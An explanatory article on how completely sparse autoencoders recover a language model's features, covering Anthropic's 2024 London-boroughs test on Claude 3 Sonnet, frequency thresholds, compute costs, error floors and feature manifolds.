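# Feature completeness: how far sparse autoencoders are from finding all of a model's features

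## What the 2024 test on Claude 3 Sonnet measured

Feature completeness is the extent to which an interpretability method recovers everything a neural network represents internally. The question arises mostly for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks trained to break a language model's internal activity into units that people can often understand. In May 2024, a team at Anthropic applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, then its mid-sized commercial model, and checked whether each concept from familiar lists had its own unit. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reports units for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Sonnet could list them all.

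Researchers have three explanations for the gap measured in 2024. Some think the missing features are rare and that larger SAEs would find them. Others expect SAEs to miss features at any size. Still others doubt that a model has a fixed list of features.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, and each layer adds to the numbers in that list. The running total is called the residual stream, and its values at a given layer are the model's activations at that layer. Anthropic has not published the length of the list for Claude 3 Sonnet. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that it is more than 10,000 numbers per token.

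One of these numbers on its own rarely means much to a person. Interpretability researchers treat the whole list as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per number, and look for meaningful directions in that space. In a well-known early example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". A feature is something the model itself represents, and researchers usually take it to be a direction.

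A space of 10,000 dimensions has room for only 10,000 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these extra directions to store many more features than they have dimensions. The features interfere with one another somewhat, but the interference is tolerable as long as few are active at once. This is plausible because most text has nothing to do with any particular feature, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge. If the hypothesis is right, each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from an enormous unknown set. Working out the set from the sums is called dictionary learning, and an SAE is one approximate way of doing it.

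### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an activation vector **x** into a much longer list of numbers, one for each of the SAE's *F* units, or latents:

$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + c_i)$$

Here *a* is the latent's activity. Each latent has its own weights **e** and its own offset *c*, and the ReLU function replaces any negative result with zero. A latent is therefore either off or on to some positive degree. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector. It starts from a constant vector **b** and adds one direction **d** per latent, scaled by how active that latent is:

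$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{b} + a_1\mathbf{d}_1 + a_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + a_F\mathbf{d}_F$$

Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over a great many tokens:

$$\text{loss} = \|\mathbf{x}' - \mathbf{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,\big(a_1\|\mathbf{d}_1\| + a_2\|\mathbf{d}_2\| + \dots + a_F\|\mathbf{d}_F\|\big)$$

The squared error penalizes bad reconstructions. The sum after it is the sparsity penalty, which grows with each latent's activity. The penalty includes the length of each latent's direction because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the activity and lengthening the direction to match, without changing the reconstruction. The constant λ, which the Anthropic team set to 5, controls the tradeoff between accuracy and sparsity.

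The full set of latents is the dictionary, and the number of latents is its width. Templeton and colleagues also call the latents "features", but the two need separate names here because completeness depends on whether the model's features have latents in the dictionary. No term in the loss rewards a latent for matching a human concept, or a dictionary for covering a list of concepts. The team used the loss as a proxy for interpretability and acknowledged having no "ground truth" objective to optimize instead.

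### The three dictionaries

The team trained three SAEs on Sonnet's residual stream halfway through the model, where it expected to find abstract features and where training took less compute than on the model's other internal activity. In all three, the average number of latents active on a token, known as L0, was below 300. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

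Many latents were dead, meaning they never activated over a sample of 10 million tokens. The share of dead latents rose steeply with the autoencoder's width.

| Dictionary | Latents | Dead | Alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million |

The largest dictionary is eight times as wide as the 4M one but has only a little over four times as many working latents. Some latents may also be wrongly counted as dead, which would probably happen to a latent for something that appears once in 100 million tokens. The team expected better training methods to reduce the share of dead latents.

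### The completeness test

The researchers tested how well the dictionaries covered a family of concepts by checking each concept separately. They gave Sonnet a short prompt naming the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and kept the five latents with the highest activation on the last token. An automated pipeline then had Sonnet explain what each latent responds to, based on text that activates it. A human rater judged whether the concept, or some subset of it, was the most important part of any of the five explanations.

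In the Feynman case, the rater would fail an explanation that mentioned mid-20th century physicists "such as" Richard Feynman, but would just pass one with "especially" in place of "such as". Templeton and colleagues say most cases were much clearer than this.

A latent broader than the concept being tested does not count. For example, Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAEs, lists a latent from Google's Gemma 2 9B model with the explanation "references to London, including its neighborhoods and notable locations". A latent like this may well fire on text about Hackney, but it would not count as a feature for Hackney. Under the subset rule, a latent that responded only to some part of Hackney would count.

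Wider dictionaries covered more concepts, and the concepts mentioned most often in text were the most likely to have a latent. But even the 34M dictionary lacked latents for some concepts that Sonnet had learned. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, and could name tens of streets in many of them, but the team found latents for about 60% of the 32 boroughs, or roughly 19. The researchers concluded that the model contains many more features than they had found, and that even larger SAEs might extract them.

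The sample is so small that one borough changes the result by three percentage points, and London's boroughs are not a random sample of the knowledge in Sonnet.

### What the count can get wrong

The test checks only the five strongest latents on one token of one prompt, where a few hundred may be active. In the version of the paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for interpretability research, the team lists the five strongest latents on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". The strongest is the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge itself. The other four respond to the word "bridge" in several languages, to words in phrases involving "Golden Gate", to "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and to landmarks such as Machu Picchu. A concept with a weaker latent could easily rank sixth, and the test would count it as missing. Elsewhere in the paper, the team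 says that the strongest latents on a prompt often concern syntax, punctuation or specific words, and that filtering across several prompts was very useful for getting around this.

Another example in the paper shows that a relevant latent can rank low by activation. Given a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, Sonnet has to get from Bryant to Los Angeles to California to Sacramento. The latent for the Los Angeles Lakers was among the five that mattered most to the answer, yet it ranked 70th by activation across the prompt, and the California latent ranked 97th. The example is only loosely comparable to the completeness test, because its prompt never names the Lakers, whereas the completeness test names its concept outright. Still, the test's five-latent cutoff is a reason to think that 60% is too low.

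Faulty explanations can make the figure too high or too low. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) repeated parts of Anthropic's work using Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. One latent has the machine-written explanation "references to coffee", but it fires on the letters "coff" and so also on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words like "casket". A rater who saw only the explanation would have credited the dictionary with a coffee latent. The paper's examples are hand-picked, so they show that such errors happen but not how often.

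The test could also have missed a latent that exists. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) asked a language model to write new sentences meant to activate a given latent. The sentences were less likely to activate it when the request included a machine-written explanation of the latent, apparently because some explanations were too general. The Sonnet test would have counted a precise Hackney latent as a miss if its explanation was vague.

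A larger dictionary can also score higher on a coverage test simply because more latents give more chances of a lucky match. In work on image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that the score for matching latents to labelled concepts rose steadily as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents, even when the SAE was untrained. The Sonnet test is less exposed to this because a person checks the meaning of five candidates, whatever the dictionary's size, but Templeton and colleagues report no untrained dictionary for comparison.

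Templeton and colleagues point out that several latents can express a concept together. If a dictionary had one latent for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state", the two together would specify New York City. Some or all of the 13 missing boroughs could be present in Sonnet's reconstructed activations in this way, but the test would still record them as absent because it counts only dedicated latents.

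It is still unclear how well such combinations track concepts. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) offers preliminary evidence that the set of latents active on a text is a meaningful unit of analysis. Similarity measured by the overlap between these sets agreed with human conceptual structure, though more weakly than cosine similarity, a standard measure of how nearly two vectors point the same way.

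### Whether latents fire whenever their concept is present

A borough that passes the test has a latent that fired on one prompt naming it. The latent's usefulness also depends on its specificity, which is the likelihood that the concept is present when the latent fires, and its sensitivity, which is the likelihood that the latent fires when the concept is present.

The 2024 paper has good evidence on specificity, at least for four latents that the team chose because they were straightforward to interpret. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, scored about 1,000 activations of each latent on a scale from 0 (the explanation is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations matched the explanations closely, and weak ones less so. The paper has little evidence on sensitivity beyond a basic check, in which the Golden Gate Bridge latent fired strongly on the opening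 sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

Two months later, Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson returned to the problem in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of early results that the team asked readers to treat like informal remarks at a lab meeting. For each of the same four concepts, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 text snippets and rate the concept's relevance from 0 to 10. Then they checked whether the matching latent fired anywhere in the relevant snippets. The Golden Gate Bridge came up too rarely to yield enough data. For the other three concepts (brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions), the latent mostly stayed off, even in snippets with very high ratings. For example, a passage on axon growth in the central nervous system scored 10 for brain sciences and a description of Angkor Wat scored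 9 for tourist attractions, but neither activated the matching latent on any token.

Other latents fired on some of the text that the brain sciences latent missed. One fired very close to the word "brain" in contexts where the brain sciences latent often did not. Turner and colleagues took this as some evidence that families of latents represent broad topics jointly, so that the sensitivity of one latent is a poor guide to how well the whole SAE captures a concept. But they could not account for every clear instance of a concept by adding up interpretable latents, and they acknowledged that, in the worst case, the dictionaries might still fail to capture the breadth of Sonnet's knowledge on important topics.

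Tian and colleagues later reported much higher figures, probably mostly because they measured something different. They worked with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. For each latent, they collected 15 pieces of text that activate it, had GPT-4.1-mini write 10 similar ones, and measured how many of the new texts activated the latent. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in dictionaries of a million. Turner and colleagues had started from a concept as a person would name it, whereas Tian and colleagues started from the latent's own examples, and a latent can respond reliably to text like those examples while missing most of the text that its label suggests.

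Some latents failed even on the easier measure. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. Human raters could seldom tell the texts that failed to activate a latent from real activating examples. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes one known cause, feature absorption. For example, a latent for "math" may fail to fire on a passage about algebra because a more specific algebra latent fires there.

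The decline from about 0.93 to 0.86 matters for completeness because wider dictionaries gain latents while the average latent becomes less reliable. Tian and colleagues also had to exclude latents that fired fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens and those that did not respond to shortened examples. These filters removed 79% of the latents in the million-wide dictionaries. The sensitivity of rare latents, which are the most likely to represent a minor borough or a single street, has not been measured.

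### How far short the authors thought they were

No one appears to have replicated the borough result. Ronge and colleagues repeated the extraction of latents, the specificity check and steering (turning a latent up or down to change the model's output), but not the completeness test. The 60% figure is therefore based on one dictionary for one model from early 2024.

The borough result does not estimate the share of Sonnet's features that the team had found, because boroughs are large and fairly well-known places, and Sonnet could often name dozens of streets in each one that nobody tested. In their discussion of limitations, Templeton and colleagues wrote that they did not believe they had found anywhere near all the features in Sonnet, even within the one layer they studied, and that they were quite likely "orders of magnitude short". They had no estimate of how many features there are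 and no way of telling when they had found them all. They thought that finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more computing power than training Sonnet had, and that better algorithms were therefore necessary.

They also doubted the goal itself, adding in parentheses "if that's even the right frame!" Ronge and colleagues make the related complaint that the paper describes falling short of a complete set of features without precisely defining what a complete set would be.

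## The view that the missing features are rare and need larger dictionaries

The simplest explanation for the missing London boroughs is that they appear too rarely in text. On this view, Sonnet has a feature for every borough, but a dictionary with about 12 million working latents has room only for more common features, and a larger dictionary would include the rest. If so, how often a concept appears in text should predict how large a dictionary must be to have a latent for it.

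### The frequency threshold

Templeton and colleagues looked for this relationship among chemical elements, cities, animals and foods (fruits and vegetables). From each category, they chose 100 to 200 concepts that vary widely in frequency and can be expressed in a single unambiguous word. They estimated each concept's frequency by counting how often its name appeared, with a space on either side, in a stand-in for the SAEs' training data. This overcounts a few words, such as "lead". Then they checked which concepts had latents in each of the three dictionaries.

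Elements that appeared often in the text almost always had a latent in the dictionary, while elements that appeared rarely or never did not. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. The frequency at which a concept became more than 50% likely to have a latent was similar in all four categories, and in each dictionary it was slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. The table gives that fraction for each dictionary.

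| Dictionary | Alive latents | One divided by alive latents | Mentions per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1.03 million | 1 in 1.03 million | about 970 |
| 4M | 2.73 million | 1 in 2.73 million | about 370 |
| 34M | 11.7 million | 1 in 11.7 million | about 85 |

A town that appears 200 times in a billion tokens would therefore probably have a latent in the 34M dictionary but not in the other two. When the team multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of alive latents, the three curves nearly coincided, forming a single S-shaped curve with frequency on a logarithmic scale.

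By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion alive latents to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. That is 85 times as many alive latents as the 34M dictionary has, and nobody has trained a dictionary that large.

Templeton and colleagues speculate that the pattern may be connected to Zipf's law, under which the *n*th most common item is roughly 1/*n* times as frequent as the most common one. If features followed this law and a dictionary of *N* latents held the *N* most common features, the rarest of them would have a frequency proportional to 1/*N*, as the team observed. Zipf's law does not explain why the threshold is so close to 1/*N* itself rather than a large multiple or small fraction of it.

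Two other findings fit the view that size is the problem. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake latents near the Golden Gate Bridge latent in the 4M and 34M dictionaries. The 1M dictionary had no counterpart to them, so the larger dictionaries had done more than split existing latents into finer ones. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, on properties such as sentiment and language, and searched for the single latent that best predicted the answer to each. On GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, dictionaries with more latents generally did better.

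The estimate of a billion latents is still a long extrapolation, because the three dictionaries differ in alive latents by a factor of only 11. The count of alive latents is also uncertain near the 34M dictionary's threshold, because a concept that appears once in 11.7 million tokens has about a 57% chance of appearing in the sample the team used to identify dead latents.

### Which frequency matters

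The SAEs' training text closely resembled Sonnet's, so a word that was rare in one was usually rare in the other. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which frequency matters. If it is the frequency in the SAE's data, researchers could find the missing features by training the SAE on more text about those concepts. If it is the frequency in Sonnet's data, the model may have learned only a weak feature for a rare concept, or no dedicated feature at all, and training the SAE on more text would help less.

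The amount of training may also have mattered. The team chose the number of training steps for the 34M dictionary using scaling laws, which are fitted trends relating performance to computing power. Under those trends, the best number of steps and the best number of latents both rose with the computing budget. The largest dictionary was probably trained on more text than the smaller ones, so the effects of extra latents and extra text cannot be separated in this study.

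### Olah's argument from coffee shops

Chris Olah, a co-author of the 2024 paper, argued in Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates* that the missing features greatly outnumber the known ones. The largest dictionary, which he described as resolving 13 million features, had latents for some of San Francisco's neighborhoods. But Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops in the city and about which streets intersect. Olah estimated that each neighborhood has at least a hundred businesses, streets and parks. He took this to suggest that there are at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer in the data, which would put the total at 1.3 billion or more.

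Chris Olah made the same argument about people. Claude had information about him, but the team was a long way from extracting a "Chris Olah" feature. He also suggested that there might be "memorization features", each responding to a particular passage the model had memorized. These could be extremely numerous and almost never active.

Olah called features that are too rare to find "dark matter". Other researchers use the term for the part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct. He compared dictionary learning to a telescope that first shows the brightest stars and then, as it improves, fainter ones. The rarest features might be the vast majority, though he thought them less important because they seldom come up. He wrote that without a major breakthrough, it might be "effectively impossible" to find features below some level of rarity. He considered it an open question whether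 anyone could make dictionary learning orders of magnitude more efficient.

Olah's estimate depends on each coffee shop having its own feature. If Claude instead combines more general features, as in the New York City example, knowing a hundred times as many places would not require a hundred times as many features.

### Estimates of the total

OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), a summary of the work by Gao and colleagues, gives a higher range. It says that fully mapping the concepts in a frontier model might take "billions or trillions of features", but it gives no calculation. The total probably also depends on the model, since Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error.

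Researchers can also ask how many features would fit in a model of a given width. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, distinguishes seven quantities that researchers have called capacity, which imply very different numbers of features.

The most generous answer comes from counting directions that are almost at right angles, because their number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But a model also has to tell sums of these directions apart, and it may not be able to even if every pair is well separated. Shi and colleagues give the example of three arrows in a plane, each 120 degrees from the others. If all three features are equally active, the arrows cancel out, just as if none were active.

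Results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, take sums into account. Suppose that at most *k* of *d* features are active at once. With suitable directions and a suitable decoding method, *m* dimensions are enough to recover them if *m* is at least *Ck* log(*d*/*k*), where *C* is a constant. Solving for the number of features gives

$$d = k\,e^{m/(Ck)}$$

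The formula does little to narrow down how many features Sonnet could have. With rough figures of 10,000 dimensions and 300 active features, it allows about 90 quadrillion features if *C* is 1, but only about 5 billion if *C* is 2. Nobody knows the right constant for a trained model, or whether its feature directions meet the theorem's conditions. The figure of 300 is an upper limit on the average number of active latents in Anthropic's SAEs, and the number of active features in Sonnet itself could be quite different.

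The figure is much lower for the number of features a network can compute, because computing a feature takes more room than storing it. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit for certain families of true-or-false functions. Under assumptions about the network's depth and parameters, the number of outputs that a layer of width *m* can compute grows no faster than *m*²/log *m*. For 10,000 dimensions that is around 10 million, again ignoring an unknown constant. Little can be concluded from how close this is to the number of alive latents in the 34M dictionary, because the residual stream accumulates the results of many layers and nobody has shown that Sonnet's features resemble the functions in the theorem.

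Dictionary width alone therefore doesn't give a firm total for the number of features. Olah's estimate of over a billion has the advantage of starting from things Claude demonstrably knew, but it extrapolates from a guess about one city to everything else.

### What completeness would cost

The computing power needed to train an SAE is proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, and each step uses a fixed amount of text. Templeton and colleagues also assume that the amount of text needed to learn *N* features is proportional to *N*, because an SAE has to see a feature a certain number of times to learn it and rarer features take longer to come up.

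Together, these two relationships imply that the computing power needed to train a dictionary grows with the square of the number of latents. A dictionary with 100 times as many latents would need 100 times as much text and 100 times as much computing power per token, or about 10,000 times as much computing power overall. This figure is an inference, and no one has measured it. By the same reasoning, going from 11.7 million alive latents to a billion would take about 7,000 times as much computing power as the 34M dictionary did, for one layer of one model.

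Measurements from smaller increases in dictionary size suggest that less text and computing power would be needed. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries until their reconstruction error stopped improving, and found that the number of tokens this took grew as the number of latents to the power 0.6 for GPT-2 small and 0.65 for GPT-4. At those rates, 100 times the latents would need only 16 to 20 times the text and 1,600 to 2,000 times the computing power. But they say the trend "must break at some point", because each latent would otherwise have almost no text to learn from. Reconstruction error can also level off well before an SAE has learned the rarest features, because those features contribute little to the average error.

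Gao and colleagues trained their largest dictionary, which has 16 million latents for GPT-4, on 40 billion tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would have come up only about 40 times.

### Cheaper dictionaries

Some of the compute used to train dictionaries in 2024 was wasted on dead latents, and this was avoidable. About 65% of the latents in Anthropic's 34M dictionary were dead, compared with 7% in OpenAI's 16-million-latent one. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI initialized each latent's encoder weights to its decoder direction and added a loss term that trained dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones missed. Their dictionary ended up with about 15 million alive latents, more than Anthropic's had at twice the width. If the frequency threshold holds for other models, fixing dead latents would improve coverage roughly as much as making the dictionary two or three times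 as wide.

Templeton and colleagues suggested going further with a mixture of experts, which divides a network into parts and uses only some of them on each input. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) built such an SAE for GPT-2 small in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*. A small routing network sends each activation vector to just one of several expert SAEs. This design often matched the reconstruction error of an ordinary SAE with about a tenth of the computing power.

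At equal width, however, it reconstructed the activations less accurately than the ordinary SAE. However the features are divided among the experts, some that occur together end up in different experts, so several experts have to learn the same feature. Between 5% and 10% of the latents had a near-duplicate elsewhere in the dictionary, compared with essentially none in the ordinary SAE. The gap in accuracy narrowed as the dictionaries grew.

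Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Redundancy*, got worse results from the same design. In their tests, also on GPT-2, it did no better than an ordinary SAE with the same computing power and 1/32 as many latents. The ordinary SAE had 768 latents, far fewer than in the earlier comparison, which may explain some of the disagreement. Xu and colleagues changed the design to use several experts at once and exaggerate the differences between latents within each expert. They report 24% lower reconstruction error and 99% less redundancy than existing mixture-of-experts SAEs.

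If the compute required grows with the square of the number of latents, even a reliable tenfold saving would allow a dictionary only about three times as large. Routing also doesn't address the shortage of examples of rare concepts, which still have to appear in the training text.

Training SAEs on gradients as well as activations is meant to help with that shortage. Gradients add information about how a small change in the activations would affect the model's predictions. In April 2024, researchers at Anthropic proposed adding terms to the loss so that only a few latents would account for the effect on the predictions. They hoped this would let an SAE learn rare features from less data. In a brief trial on a one-layer model, the resulting latents seemed about as good as ordinary ones, but the researchers did not consider the trial conclusive.

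*Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) used gradients to help choose which SAE latents are active on each token. At a given sparsity, the resulting reconstructions preserved the model's behavior better than those of ordinary SAEs, and there was evidence that the latents were more effective for steering. Neither improvement shows that an SAE can learn a rare concept from fewer examples.

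### Dictionaries for one subject

A researcher who cares about a particular subject can use much less compute by training on text where its concepts are common. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, began with a general SAE of 16,384 latents for Google's Gemma 2B. They used 9,200 tokens of physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of similar text from a general web collection, then continued training the SAE on the retrieved text. For comparison, they also continued training the original SAE on the full collection.

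A token in the physics papers counted as covered if it was among the ten tokens that at least one latent most strongly promotes as the model's next word. The specialized SAE covered a much larger share of the rare tokens, many of them physics terms, and the result was similar for toxic language. This measures coverage of words rather than concepts, since a latent can promote a word without representing the concept behind it.

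A concept's frequency in the SAE's training text must account for at least part of the effect, because coverage of rare terms in the same model changed when only that text differed. The concept's frequency in the model's own training data could matter too.

In a more practical test, Muhamed and colleagues used a set of professional biographies and a classifier built on Pythia-70M, a small open model. The classifier had learned to distinguish professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. The researchers switched off the latents most responsible for this and measured accuracy on the worst-scoring of the four combinations of gender and profession. Accuracy was 76.0% with general SAEs and 88.5% with specialized ones. When they cut the SAEs to an eighth of their width before specializing them, it was still 78.8%. Most of the advantage disappeared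 when they retrained the classifier after switching off the latents, with full-width general SAEs at 89.0% and specialized ones at 89.5%.

Specialized training still favors the most common concepts within the subject. To counter this, the researchers tried a tilted loss, which gives more weight to the examples that the SAE reconstructs worst:

$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} e^{tL_i}\right)$$

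Here *L* is the ordinary loss on each of the *B* examples in a batch. When *t* is close to zero, the formula gives roughly the average loss, and as *t* grows it approaches the loss on the worst example. With a large *t*, the SAE covered more rare tokens, and machine-written explanations predicted its latents' activity better. The latents also became broader, which makes them better for detecting a concept than for precise control. Training can be slower and less stable.

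A specialist SAE for London might well find the missing boroughs and many of their streets. But somebody has to choose the subject and supply representative text, so the method cannot be relied on to find rare features that nobody has thought to look for. Covering every subject this way would also require a great many dictionaries, and training them all could take as much compute as training one large general dictionary.

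## The view that larger dictionaries alone will still miss features

Some researchers conclude that larger dictionaries will still miss features unless SAEs are designed or trained differently. In experiments so far, an SAE's error has not kept shrinking toward zero as researchers added latents, and dictionaries with one latent for every feature have not found all the features.

### The error floor

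A common measure of an SAE's error is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction misses. Gao and colleagues first tried to describe their SAEs with a plain power law, under which each doubling of the dictionary cuts the error by the same percentage. The fit improved substantially when they added a constant that does not shrink as the dictionary grows. For GPT-4, this floor depends on *k*, the number of latents that may be active on each token:

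$$\text{floor} \approx 0.27\,k^{-0.085}$$

The floor on unexplained variance is about 20% with 32 active latents and 18% with 128. Gao and colleagues had not been sure there would be a floor. They suggested that activations might contain other kinds of structure, or even some unstructured noise, which is much harder for an SAE to model.

The floor describes a trend among existing dictionaries, not a hard limit. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent, by having a latent for every possible direction. Such a dictionary would reveal nothing about the model, so reconstruction error doesn't show whether a dictionary is complete.

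### What the error contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for missing features in the error itself. (Their "dark matter" is this error, not Olah's rare features.) They worked mainly with Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google released for its Gemma 2 models. For each SAE, they fitted a matrix **B** that predicts the error from the original activation:

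$$\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{B}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{r}$$

They call **Bx** the linear error and the remainder **r** the nonlinear error. A feature with no latent should appear mainly in the linear error, because a linear map can read a direction off the activation. Mistakes the SAE introduces, such as giving a latent the wrong strength, depend on the activation in more complicated ways and should appear mainly in the nonlinear error.

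At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 latents active per token, the nonlinear error stayed at about 12.2% of the variance whatever the dictionary's width. The total error at width *W* followed this curve:

$$\text{FVU} = 0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}$$

Only the second term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and Engels and colleagues attribute it to features missing from the dictionary. The constant 18.6% consists of the nonlinear error and another 6.4% that is linear. The table gives the formula's results for three widths, the last far larger than that of any existing dictionary.

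| Width | Absent features | Lasting linear error | Nonlinear error | Total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 12.5% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 31.1% |
| 1 million | 3.4% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 22.0% |
| 1 billion | 0.4% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 19.0% |

If the trend continued, making the dictionary a thousand times wider would reduce the error only from 22% to 19%.

Engels and colleagues have two main reasons to think that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features than the linear error. First, they tested how well a linear formula could predict a vector's squared length from the vector. This should work if the vector is a sum of nearly perpendicular features, each either off or on at a fixed strength, because each active feature then adds a fixed amount to the squared length. The prediction was almost perfect for the original activations, but notably worse for the nonlinear error than for the linear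 error. Second, they trained a new SAE on each kind of error. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of it unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower for interpretability.

These last differences are small, and an SAE that explains 41% of the nonlinear error may well be finding some features in it. In a simulation, the researchers treated SAE reconstructions as real activations and added noise to the SAE's output to imitate its mistakes. The estimated nonlinear error had a correlation of 0.90 with the added noise. But a similar simulation built from random directions did not work as expected, so the method depends on how the features are arranged.

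Whatever the nonlinear error consists of, it affects the model's predictions. When the researchers added either kind of error back to the reconstruction, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to the amount restored. A slower and more careful search for the best latents on each token reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. The nonlinear error may not stay constant at every layer as dictionaries grow, however. At four other layers of the Gemma models it fell somewhat, though too few SAEs were available to be sure.

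The floor is also little help in estimating how many rare features are missing, because rare features barely affect the average error. A billion features that are each active on one token in a billion would add only about one active feature to the average token, for which the SAE already uses about 60 latents. Olah's missing features for coffee shops could fit within the 3.4% that the formula assigns to absent features at a width of one million.

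Explained variance can also make an SAE look better than it is. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied ten models in which a single direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance, because a few numbers in the activations are enormous on certain tokens. An SAE that reconstructs this direction scores well even if it misses much of the rest. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction. The effect is slight in Gemma Scope, where the error outside the main direction is typically only 2% to 5% higher than the overall error, so it does not undermine the results from Engels and colleagues.

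The error also appears to contain information about what a model has learned. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (2026) reports that detectors can be used to determine from a model's activations whether a document was in its fine-tuning data, the text used for a final round of training. The detectors worked less well on SAE reconstructions but recovered much of the lost signal from the error. The error carried more of this signal than the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and SAE. Document length, word content and the size of the activations did not explain the result.

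This fits Olah's suggestion that models have extremely rare features for memorized passages. If so, a large enough dictionary might capture them. It would also fit a signal spread across the activations in a form that no single latent could represent. Repeating the test separately on the linear and nonlinear error would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Latents that crowd onto one feature

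A larger dictionary will also miss features if training spends the extra latents on features it already has. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this would happen. They treat training as the division of *N* latents among features. If feature *i* occurs with frequency *p<sub>i</sub>* and receives *n<sub>i</sub>* latents, the SAE minimizes

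$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where *L<sub>i</sub>* is the loss that remains on that feature. If every feature is discrete, meaning simply present or absent, one latent is enough for each and a second adds nothing. The best dictionary then has one latent for each of the *N* most common features, which agrees with the frequency threshold found in Claude 3 Sonnet.

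A feature manifold is a feature that takes a continuous range of values in several dimensions. Shi and colleagues describe evidence that language models represent days, months and years as points on circles, and that changing activations in the plane of a circle changes the model's answers on two tasks. They add that this interpretation is contested, because a circle can also arise when a model compresses several correlated one-dimensional features.

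In a toy experiment, Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points around a circle. The SAEs used different latents for ever smaller arcs of the circle, and dozens of latents could each reduce the loss a little. If extra latents keep helping in this way on a common manifold, they may reduce the loss more there than they would on rare features.

The outcome depends on two rates. Suppose that the frequency of the *i*th most common feature is proportional to *i*<sup>−(1+α)</sup>, and that the loss on a feature with *n* latents is proportional to *n*<sup>−β</sup>. If β is larger than α, the number of features found, *D*, grows in proportion to the number of latents. If β is smaller than α, it grows more slowly:

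$$D \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, for example, ten times as many latents would find only five times as many features. In this regime, the most common features take up the same share of the latents however large the dictionary becomes.

A single manifold can cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were discrete. With α at 0.5 and β much smaller, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. The other 97 million latents all went to the manifold.

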